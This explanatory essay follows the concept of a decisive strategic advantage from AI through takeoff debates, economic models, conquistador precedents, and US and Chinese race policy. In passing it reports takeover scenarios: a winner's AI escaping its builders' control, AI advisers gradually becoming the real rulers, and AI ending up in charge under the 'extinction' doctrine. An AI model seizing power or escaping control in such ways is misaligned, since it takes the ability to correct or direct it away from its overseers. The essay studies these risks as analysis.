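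The rivals would win easily if they shared their discoveries with each other but not with the leader. Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends heavily on rare, talented people talking face to face, so pooling research would be harder than pooling trade. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might gain the advantage. His conclusion would then still hold, but it would be much less alarming, because the winner would be a coalition of most of the world's researchers rather than a single company.

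Christiano objected, as he had in 2014, that a company earns less by hoarding its technology than by selling it, so a hoarder would fall behind in computing power. One answer is to sell the service and keep the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo also suggested that a government could tax an economy booming because of AI and spend the revenue on a secret project. He and Christiano disagreed mainly about companies. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress accelerated.

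Kokotajlo's arithmetic errs in favour of his conclusion. In his scenario, the leader's margin shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years, and it takes a speed-up of at least 60 times to reach 30 years. For the public leads of three to eight months measured in 2026 to be worth 30 years, progress would have to be between 45 and 120 times faster.

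Leads may also shrink as progress speeds up. Suppose one project is a year ahead of its rival at the ordinary pace of research, and public technology then makes every project ten times faster on the same day. The rival can now cover that year of progress in about five weeks. The leader keeps its one-year lead only if each project speeds up when it reaches a certain level itself, because the leader then gets a year of fast progress before its rival speeds up.

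Kokotajlo planned to write a better version of the post but gave up when he decided its argument contained a big mistake. He recommended leaving the original out of a collection of the year's best posts. Another reviewer disagreed, saying the mistake changed the conclusion but did not invalidate the core claim. The claim that a slow takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage still stands, but a figure as precise as 30 per cent has little support.

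*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI improves continuously, being one step ahead of a rival may never give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The leader would have to be several steps ahead, and it could not keep that lead if capable rivals could steal its models.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain the advantage without attacking anyone, if its economy became much larger than all the others combined. Suppose that a country produces 25 per cent of world output, about the American share, and that AI lets it grow by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. To go from 25 per cent to 90 per cent of world output, the ratio has to go from 1/3 to 9, a 27-fold rise. The time required is

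ln 27 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 14 years

| Year | Country's output | Rest of the world's output | Country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 5 | 93 | 87 | 52% |
| 10 | 345 | 101 | 77% |
| 14 | 984 | 113 | 90% |

The rest of the world is about 50 per cent richer at the end than at the start. It is weaker only relative to the leader, which can now outspend it nine to one on weapons, research or anything else.

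Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether something like this could happen after AGI. Davidson does not need to assume that the leader grows faster from the start. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more workers, so larger economies may grow faster. His simple model is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. American output is about eight times British output. In this model, the American curve becomes vertical at a certain date, and nine-tenths of the way to that date American output would be 71 times British output. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

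Trade could stop a country from outgrowing the rest of the world. In Davidson's model, countries that trade freely grow like one large economy, so the countries that produce the other 75 per cent of world output could outgrow the United States by trading among themselves. To outgrow them on its own, a country would need more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so they could try to outgrow the rest as a bloc.

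Breaking off trade would hurt the leader too. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a break that temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third, which would leave each country's share of total output unchanged. If only the leader suffered this loss, the example above would take 19 years instead of 14. The break would therefore only delay the leader, as long as it can rebuild what it used to import.

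Davidson takes imitation most seriously as an obstacle. If copying the leader's technology let everyone else grow by 15 per cent a year, the leader would need 27 years to reach 90 per cent. If they grew by 25 per cent, it would need 84. He expects a lot of copying, because an American AI company would earn more by selling its services abroad. Its systems might direct workers in German factories, and the robots those factories made would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks this would take a strong, coordinated effort, perhaps by a bloc of democracies against authoritarian countries or by a small group that had seized power.

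Kokotajlo argued in the discussion of Davidson's article that people copy technology at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, a foreign company that took months to dissect a new product would learn how to make something obsolete. Davidson replied that the imitators would have good AI too. They narrowed the disagreement to how far behind that AI would be, and Davidson accepted that a six-month gap during a very fast takeoff might be too much for the followers. Kokotajlo thought even a small country with such a lead might outgrow the world if nobody attacked or embargoed it. But by then both were assuming something close to a sudden takeoff, so their exchange is weak support for domination without one.

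Resources could also run short. After 14 years of 30 per cent annual growth, the country's economy would be 39 times its original size. The United States now uses about a sixth of the world's energy. If its energy use rose in step with its output, it would need more than six times what the whole world uses today. Growth might end well before then, and the followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by taking resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

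A company would find all this harder. It might control nearly all of the world's AI labour for a while, but Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double it nine times to overtake everyone else. If it had nine months before a rival caught up, its stock of machines would have to double every month, but he expects doubling to take about a year soon after AGI. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible, but still thought the company was unlikely to succeed.

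Davidson deliberately left out the use of force. A rival whose share of world output fell every year might attack while it still could. Its nuclear weapons might also protect it, as Winter-Levy argued, since they let a poor country resist a rich one. Davidson conceded this gap in his argument, but he thought such a large economic lead would eventually produce the technology to overcome nuclear deterrence. The model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* has a similar limit, because it measures income gaps between two blocs and leaves out military power, alliances and third countries. A country that outgrew the world would therefore have enormous resources for seeking domination but would not yet have achieved it.

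### Cortés and Pizarro

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the power of a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors' power over the Aztecs. The conquistadors' technology was less overwhelming than this comparison suggests. Kokotajlo treats their conquests as evidence that a modest edge can be enough for takeover in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020).

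Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, but the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, rebelled and drove the Spaniards out in 1520, killing many of them. He made his final assault in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro invaded the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush, gave orders through him for months, then killed him and ruled through puppets.

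Steel armour, horses and guns let the Spaniards win fights while badly outnumbered. But gunpowder was scarce and armoured men could still be killed. Inca rebels later wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He gives much of the credit to diplomacy and strategy, which the Spaniards had practised in earlier conquests such as that of the Canary Islands. Pizarro could also learn from Cortés's example.

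The Tlaxcalans and other allies resented Aztec rule and used the Spaniards against an old enemy. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. Part of the Spanish advantage was that nobody in Mexico had seen a European conquest before or knew what usually came next.

Disease is the most disputed factor. Smallpox killed many people on both sides in Mexico. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war. After readers including Matthew Barnett stressed disease, Kokotajlo limited his lesson to "times of chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. He argued that the Spaniards would have been vastly outnumbered even after nine-tenths of the population had died. Barnett replied that a society with such losses is also deprived of its leaders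 and chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than nine-tenths. Barnett's argument fits Peru better than Mexico, where the Aztecs still had at least 80,000 warriors for the last battle.

Kokotajlo's third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, had no help from plague or civil war. With about a thousand European soldiers at a time, and local allies, he captured important ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons, though in 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. His career shows that a small, skilled force can seize valuable places without an epidemic, but because he took ports rather than empires, it doesn't show that such a force could take over a whole society.

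The three conquests make it plausible that a side with a small lead can defeat a much larger opponent that is divided and misjudges the danger. They are a poor guide to rivalry between the United States and China, which have studied each other for decades and would notice an attempt at domination. A struggle within one country might be a closer parallel to the conquests. Kokotajlo imagines a faction with AI advisers defeating people who have none, and the advisers gradually becoming the real rulers.

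Spain itself never came close to a decisive strategic advantage. It took 40 years to end Inca resistance, and it could not defeat its rebellious Dutch subjects, who had much the same weapons and knew how Spain fought.

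## How the advantage became an aim of states

Bostrom wrote about projects that might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and about what an AI might do with one. Ten years after his book, an official US commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. Few of the officials and executives who have talked about winning an AI race used Bostrom's phrase. Some wanted roughly the kind of advantage he had described, while others mainly wanted the world to buy American technology.

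### From an industrial plan to chip controls

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. A country could meet all these targets without gaining the power to command any other country.

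On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". That is much closer to Bostrom's definition than anything in the Chinese targets. But Putin did not explain how the leader would rule, and he added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly. Russia has never been near the front in AI, and although his remark became famous, it did not describe a plan that any government was following.

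American companies and think tanks soon began to warn of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the contest at least as consequential as the space race. As early as 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

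The National Security Commission on AI, a panel created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021. It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI, that the government tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment, and that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a September 2022 speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats these controls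 as the turning point in American policy, because they were aimed directly at the computing power behind leading AI systems. The department extended them in 2023 and 2024.

Officials justified the controls by pointing to Chinese weapons, military decision-making and surveillance, and did not mention superintelligence. However, Jason Matheny, one of several officials to whom the magazine WIRED traced the controls, had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. People who knew Bostrom's idea were therefore involved in the policy, but that doesn't show that the policy depended on it.

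### The essays of 2024

The idea reached Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, people in policy circles there came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever got it first dominate for good. Some of them called this lasting dominance a "decisive strategic advantage".

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is the best-known statement of this view. He thought a lead of only months could be decisive if it meant that the leader had far better than human-level systems while its rival had only human-level ones. He predicted that the leader could "obliterate the military power of a rival without taking significant casualties", even if the rival had nuclear weapons (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

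He also described how the United States should use such a lead. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. As in the Baruch Plan, the leader would keep its advantage until the other side had accepted the terms. Aschenbrenner expected that China, unlike Stalin, would have no alternative.

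Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a milder "entente" strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), crediting it to a draft by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, deny its rivals advanced chips and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently have the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

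The United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage in the 1990s, so the comparison with 1991 suggests something weaker. But Amodei gives the same reason as Bostrom for thinking the upper hand might last. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that AI systems could eventually help make smarter ones, so a temporary lead might become "a durable advantage".

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, turned the argument into an official recommendation. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which comes close to what Bostrom called superintelligence. It did not explain what the United States could do to China once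 it had such a system.

### Dominance through exports

President Trump ordered officials to undo Biden's AI regulations in his first week back in office. In July 2025 his administration published *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. Its first line places the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

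The people in charge of the policy meant something different from Bostrom's definition, although the phrase sounds like it. David Sacks, then the White House official responsible for AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The stack is the whole set of products needed to use AI, from chips and data storage to models. The week the plan came out, Trump signed an order creating an American AI Exports Program, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

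AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this economic kind of victory to securing oil supplies, and the military kind to building nuclear weapons. Countries can divide a market in a way that they can't divide a decisive strategic advantage. If American companies had 70 per cent of the world market, Chinese companies would still have a good business with the other 30 per cent.

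The two aims also lead to opposite policies on chips. A government that expects superintelligence to arrive within a few years and be decisive will want to keep every advanced chip away from its rival. Sacks argued that the United States should prefer Chinese AI to run on American chips, because a ban would push China to make its own. The administration has followed both lines of reasoning. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's controls, and in July it reversed the decision. The restrictions of November 2026 on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad moved policy back towards denial.

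Phenomenal World (2025) offers a commercial explanation for the turn to exports: American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn while hardware controls kept them out of foreign markets. It adds that the controls may have stimulated Chinese innovation as much as they contained it.

Other projects have used the language of a decisive contest for more limited purposes. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025) reports that his order compared the programme's scope to the Manhattan Project's. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order placed the country in a decisive race. The commission had made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project in 2024, but it wanted a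 project to build AGI.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

In 2026 the administration also pursued military leadership. In May the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security said that this made the American military "the premier AI-enabled fighting force", a claim that also falls short of Bostrom's standard.

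Trump delayed an executive order on AI that spring because he worried that it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China, The Washington Times (2026) reports. The version he signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), attributes that lead to talent, innovation and a refusal to regulate too heavily.

Trump's own statements are harder to interpret. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump replied the next day that he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

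He repeated the line at the United Nations on 22 September, replacing "AI" with "superintelligence". *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) presents this as a claim that the winner will gain a decisive global advantage. The references to domination and decisive advantage are the newspaper's, as Trump said only that the winner "wins" and that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution in the remarks it quotes.

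His use of "superintelligence" does not settle the matter either, because he had decided to use the word for all AI, which includes narrow systems such as chess programs. A week after the speech, he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence".

Company leaders have also continued to talk about a race. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

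The table sorts the main statements by what they promise the leader.

| Date | Statement | What the leader would gain | Relation to Bostrom's concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's AI plan | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Market and scientific leadership only |
| September 2017 | Putin | Rule over the world | Implies it, without a mechanism |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | A stronger military and a two-generation lead in chips | Military and industrial leadership only |
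| October 2022 | Chip controls | A rival without the best chips | Military leadership only |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | The ability to disarm even a nuclear power | Uses the concept under another name |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Lasting superiority for a group of democracies | Implies a weaker version |
| November 2024 | U.S.-China Commission | AGI before China | Implies it, without saying what AGI would bring |
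| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | World markets, technical standards and military benefits | Market and military leadership only |
| September 2026 | Trump | To "win" | Unclear |

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues that these differences in wording hardly matter, because advocates of a national race want American values to dominate the world's future, which amounts to wanting a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. This is a fair reading of Aschenbrenner but not of Sacks, whose idea of victory would leave China independent and armed.

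### How the idea changed

The holder of the advantage is a project or its AI in Bostrom's book, but a country in the policy debate. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Bostrom raised the idea while discussing open and closed development, and was not thinking of competition between great powers. This is true of Bostrom's 2017 paper but too strong as a general claim, because his book used American and Soviet weapons programmes to estimate how long a lead might be, and Shulman and Armstrong had described a race between governments in 2011.

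A newer assumption is that a country's lead is the same as its companies' lead. The most advanced American models belong to private companies, so the US government could use them to dominate other countries only if the companies cooperated or it took control of them. The AI would also have to obey whoever was in charge, which Bostrom did not take for granted.

The advantage sought has shrunk from complete world domination to a lasting lead, which is easier to achieve, but it is harder to know when the lead is large enough. A state that could dominate the world would have no reason to keep racing. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" has no such end point, because a larger lead is always conceivable. An official who follows it has reason to tighten controls whether China is catching up or falling behind.

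Opinions about the main danger have changed too. Bostrom worried most that the winner's AI would escape its builders' control. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo finds it remarkable that he later became a leading advocate of winning such a race. Amodei has since asked for a slowdown.

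Once a country sees its rival's victory as the main danger, it starts to treat the advantage as a goal rather than a hazard, because it can prevent that victory by winning itself. Trump has suggested that winning would also help to deal with the technology's risks. Bostrom's attitude was mixed. He saw benefits in a singleton but did not conclude that any particular country should try to become one. The next section examines the several further premises needed for that conclusion.

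### Did the industry create the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the 2018 warning, returned to the subject in April 2026 in *When the chips are down*, a paper with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They argue that technology companies acted as "power brokers" between the two countries, using the story of a race with China to obtain policies they wanted. They trace this from 2017 onwards through company statements, testimony to Congress, lobbying and the careers of officials. The Transformer article, by one of the co-authors, summarises the evidence.

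In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

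The companies used the same story to argue for conflicting policies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each also belonged to a network with its own links to the government. Under Biden, the influential organisations included RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank where several officials had worked. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was concerned with catastrophic risks and had close links to Anthropic. Under Trump, the influential figures came from Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the circle around the investor Peter Thiel.

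Other research supports part of this account. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all presented AI as a contest between nations in their submissions to the government as it prepared the AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its requests for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that company witnesses at Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 linked American values to lightly regulated AI, and that a number of senators then took up the link. The order of speaking is weak evidence by itself that the witnesses influenced the senators, because senators at a hearing mostly respond to witnesses.

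This evidence shows what the companies wanted and whom they knew, but not what officials would have decided without them. Companies talk about China because they expect officials to care about it already, so their speeches may be a result of the government's fears as well as a cause. Donations are also uncertain evidence of influence. Six technology companies gave $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund, together about 2.5 per cent of the $239 million it raised. The industry's larger political donations, such as the more than $100 million in the Leading the Future group, came after the race had become official policy.

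The article also wrongly includes AI model weights, which the government first tried to control in January 2025, in the export controls of October 2022. Another weakness is that Transformer, which Hashim edits, gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The article discloses this and still describes the foundation's influence at some length, so there is no obvious sign that the funding softened the account.

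### The other explanation

Officials may simply have been responding to events. China announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI, and the Commerce Department referred to this ambition when it introduced the 2022 controls. The department had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020, before most officials had heard of AGI. AI also improved rapidly in these years. It would have been negligent for a government to ignore these developments, whatever the companies said.

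*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, supports this explanation. It reviews academic and policy writing and concludes that the main driver of the narrative is securitisation, in which officials and commentators come to treat a subject as a matter of national security. AI is easily treated this way because many of its uses are both civilian and military. An article summarised by the British International Studies Association similarly finds that the American narrative is about using AI to preserve the country's global leadership and military superiority, aims much older than the AI industry.

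The events of September 2026 also suggest that the race no longer depends on the industry's support, if it ever did. The industry's best-known leaders, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, asked for a slower pace, though their companies were among those that had done most to promote the race. The president rejected the idea within a day, citing the lead over China. He was not defying the whole industry, since other companies still wanted speed.

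China's behaviour is a weaker explanation for the belief in a race to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls only for exploring ways to develop general AI. China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has not gathered the country's scarce computing power into one project, which it would probably have to do to build AGI first.

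China may still be competing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and their companies' models are only months behind the American ones. Their lower spending may reflect a shortage of chips and money rather than a lack of ambition. The government could also change its mind, or keep a project secret. But Americans who said China was already racing for a decisive advantage were going beyond the public evidence.

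The two explanations are compatible if they account for different things. Chinese ambitions and real progress in AI are enough to explain why the United States wanted to stay ahead. They do not explain why it first treated chips as something to deny China and then, in 2025, as something to sell, since Chinese AI was getting stronger throughout. The policy changed after the companies and thinkers closest to the White House changed. These companies and thinkers seem to have influenced what Washington thought it was competing for more than its desire to win.

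Ideas about what the advantage would bring also spread socially. In an essay published by the Lowy Institute, a writer says Silicon Valley's views became easier to understand after learning the term "decisive strategic advantage". People at parties in San Francisco had told the writer that AI would solve manufacturing or climate change, and insisted that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chips. The writer pointed out that Beijing had wanted Taiwan for about seven decades, but did not persuade them.

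### Those who seek the advantage and those who do not

Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion about the future of AI into three doctrines. The doctrines differ mainly on how powerful AI will become and whether people will control it.

| Doctrine | Could advanced AI let one side overwhelm all others? | Would people control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes, perhaps within a few years | Yes |
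| Extinction | It would be powerful enough | Probably not, so humanity would lose |
| Replacement | No | Yes, as with other technologies |

Believers in dominance expect an intelligence explosion to put the leader in AI too far ahead for rivals to catch up. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences that make nuclear weapons useless, and would stop every other AI programme by threats or force. Believers in extinction accept most of this but disagree about the last step, because they expect the AI itself to end up in charge.

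According to the replacement doctrine, AI will do much of the work that people do now, but it will not upset the balance between great powers. China's official plans fit this doctrine best. So do Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI and Sacks's view of AI competition as a contest for customers, although their administration's plan has "dominance" in its first line. Each country is therefore divided between those who seek a decisive strategic advantage and those who do not, and the word "dominance" does not reliably show who is on which side.

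Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many people do not fit neatly into one camp. Bostrom shares the dominance camp's view of how powerful AI could become and the extinction camp's fear of losing control of it. Amodei has argued for a lasting democratic lead and has also warned about losing control. The classification therefore works better for arguments than for people. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, founded ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so he and his co-authors are not neutral observers of the debate. But they quote each side's own words, which makes their descriptions easy to check.

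Anthropic told investors, in a document that TechCrunch obtained, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". By the end of 2026 the leaders had not pulled away. Several American companies were still competing at the front, and the best Chinese models were months behind. The prediction was about later generations of AI, so it may yet come true.

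Amadori and colleagues also find that people who hold the dominance doctrine are often unsure who will win. Aschenbrenner called China "a formidable adversary" with a clear path to competing seriously. Such writers recommend racing as the way to improve the odds, but do not promise victory. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a winning state would remain stable at home, since whoever controlled the AI might no longer need the support of the state's other citizens.

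## The argument for getting there first, premise by premise

People who want their country to win the race often compress the argument into a sentence: whoever builds superintelligence first will rule, so it had better be us. Mateusz, a researcher at the organisation Convergence Analysis, points out that this hides several claims, any of which could be false. A decisive strategic advantage might be possible, and good for the United States to have, but out of its reach in the time available. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

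1. Advanced AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A state that gets ahead can stay ahead long enough to use it.
3. If we do not get the advantage, a hostile rival will.
4. The winner will control its AI.
5. The winner will use its power acceptably.
6. Racing leads to a better expected outcome than not racing.

In this argument, "we" nearly always means the United States, and the rival is China. The premises do not have to be certain. A government that saw a 10 per cent chance of permanent subjection might reasonably spend a great deal to avoid it. But a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI would justify as much effort to avoid it, so pointing to a small chance of disaster doesn't settle the matter for either side.

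Earlier sections covered the first two premises. The advantage seems possible if AI progress accelerates for long enough, although nuclear weapons are an obstacle. The current public lead of three to eight months may or may not be enough to secure it. Mateusz adds that if the advantage is unattainable, racing for it could leave both countries worse off, with more dangerous weapons and neither able to dominate.

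### What China is trying to do

In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) described two races with China, one for commercial dominance and an economic and military edge, and the other for superintelligence. Most of the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is in the first race.

The main official document is the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one, and that the government aims to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and swarms, then calls on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The translation is from the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, which notes that the phrase is less than half a sentence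 in a 140-page document.

Analysts disagree about how much the phrase matters. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds its tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 best language models. The plan is bolder about technology in general. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that it promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. A government that believed AGI would decide who ruled the world would probably have chosen a stronger verb for it than "explore".

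Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting them into machines. He attributed this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. The distinction matters because Beijing's priorities might stay the same even if chips became plentiful. Some Chinese engineers clearly feel the shortage. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

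The Chinese government has not acted as if it were desperate to close that gap. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get permission to buy them, and that American officials' remarks suggested none had yet been sold. A state racing to build superintelligence would presumably have taken the chips. Beijing may have been protecting its own chip industry, which would make sense if it expected the contest to last decades rather than months.

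China has not pooled its companies' resources either. Graylin describes Chinese laboratories fighting one another to survive, and says that before January 2025 neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved. China is also spending less. American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan, which is roughly $140 billion, or about a sixth of the American commitment for a single year.

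Chinese companies also give their models away. In an essay for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li (周力, 2026) lists three leading models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, whose makers have published the weights. A government that wanted a decisive lead over every other country would probably not allow this. Zhou describes AI as a field in which countries compete for the "commanding heights" (制高点) of future development, but he treats it first of all as a tool that people made, and he discusses factories, customer service and electricity supplies rather than superintelligence.

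Other evidence suggests that China is racing to AGI, and it grew during 2026. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* concludes that DeepSeek's rise confirmed such a race, and that the national government shares the goal of AGI with companies and research institutes. The Five-Year Plan lends this some support, though it calls for exploring paths to AGI, which is far short of racing to it. Companies have been more direct. Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025, according to CSET's summary of an NBC report. By June 2026, the South China Morning Post was describing a race between China and the US for self-improving AI (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

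Self-improvement matters more here than AGI, because Bostrom's argument for a decisive lead depends on it. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though he adds that such views can change quickly.

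The Communist Party has also started to discuss the subject. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The Wire China had earlier found that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was close. A party that takes an intelligence explosion seriously might try to prevent one or to have the first, and the article did not call for slowing down. Chinese leaders also have the more ordinary worry that AI will weaken their hold on the country. VandeHei quotes the head of Chinese intelligence warning publicly in September of "cognitive warfare against China".

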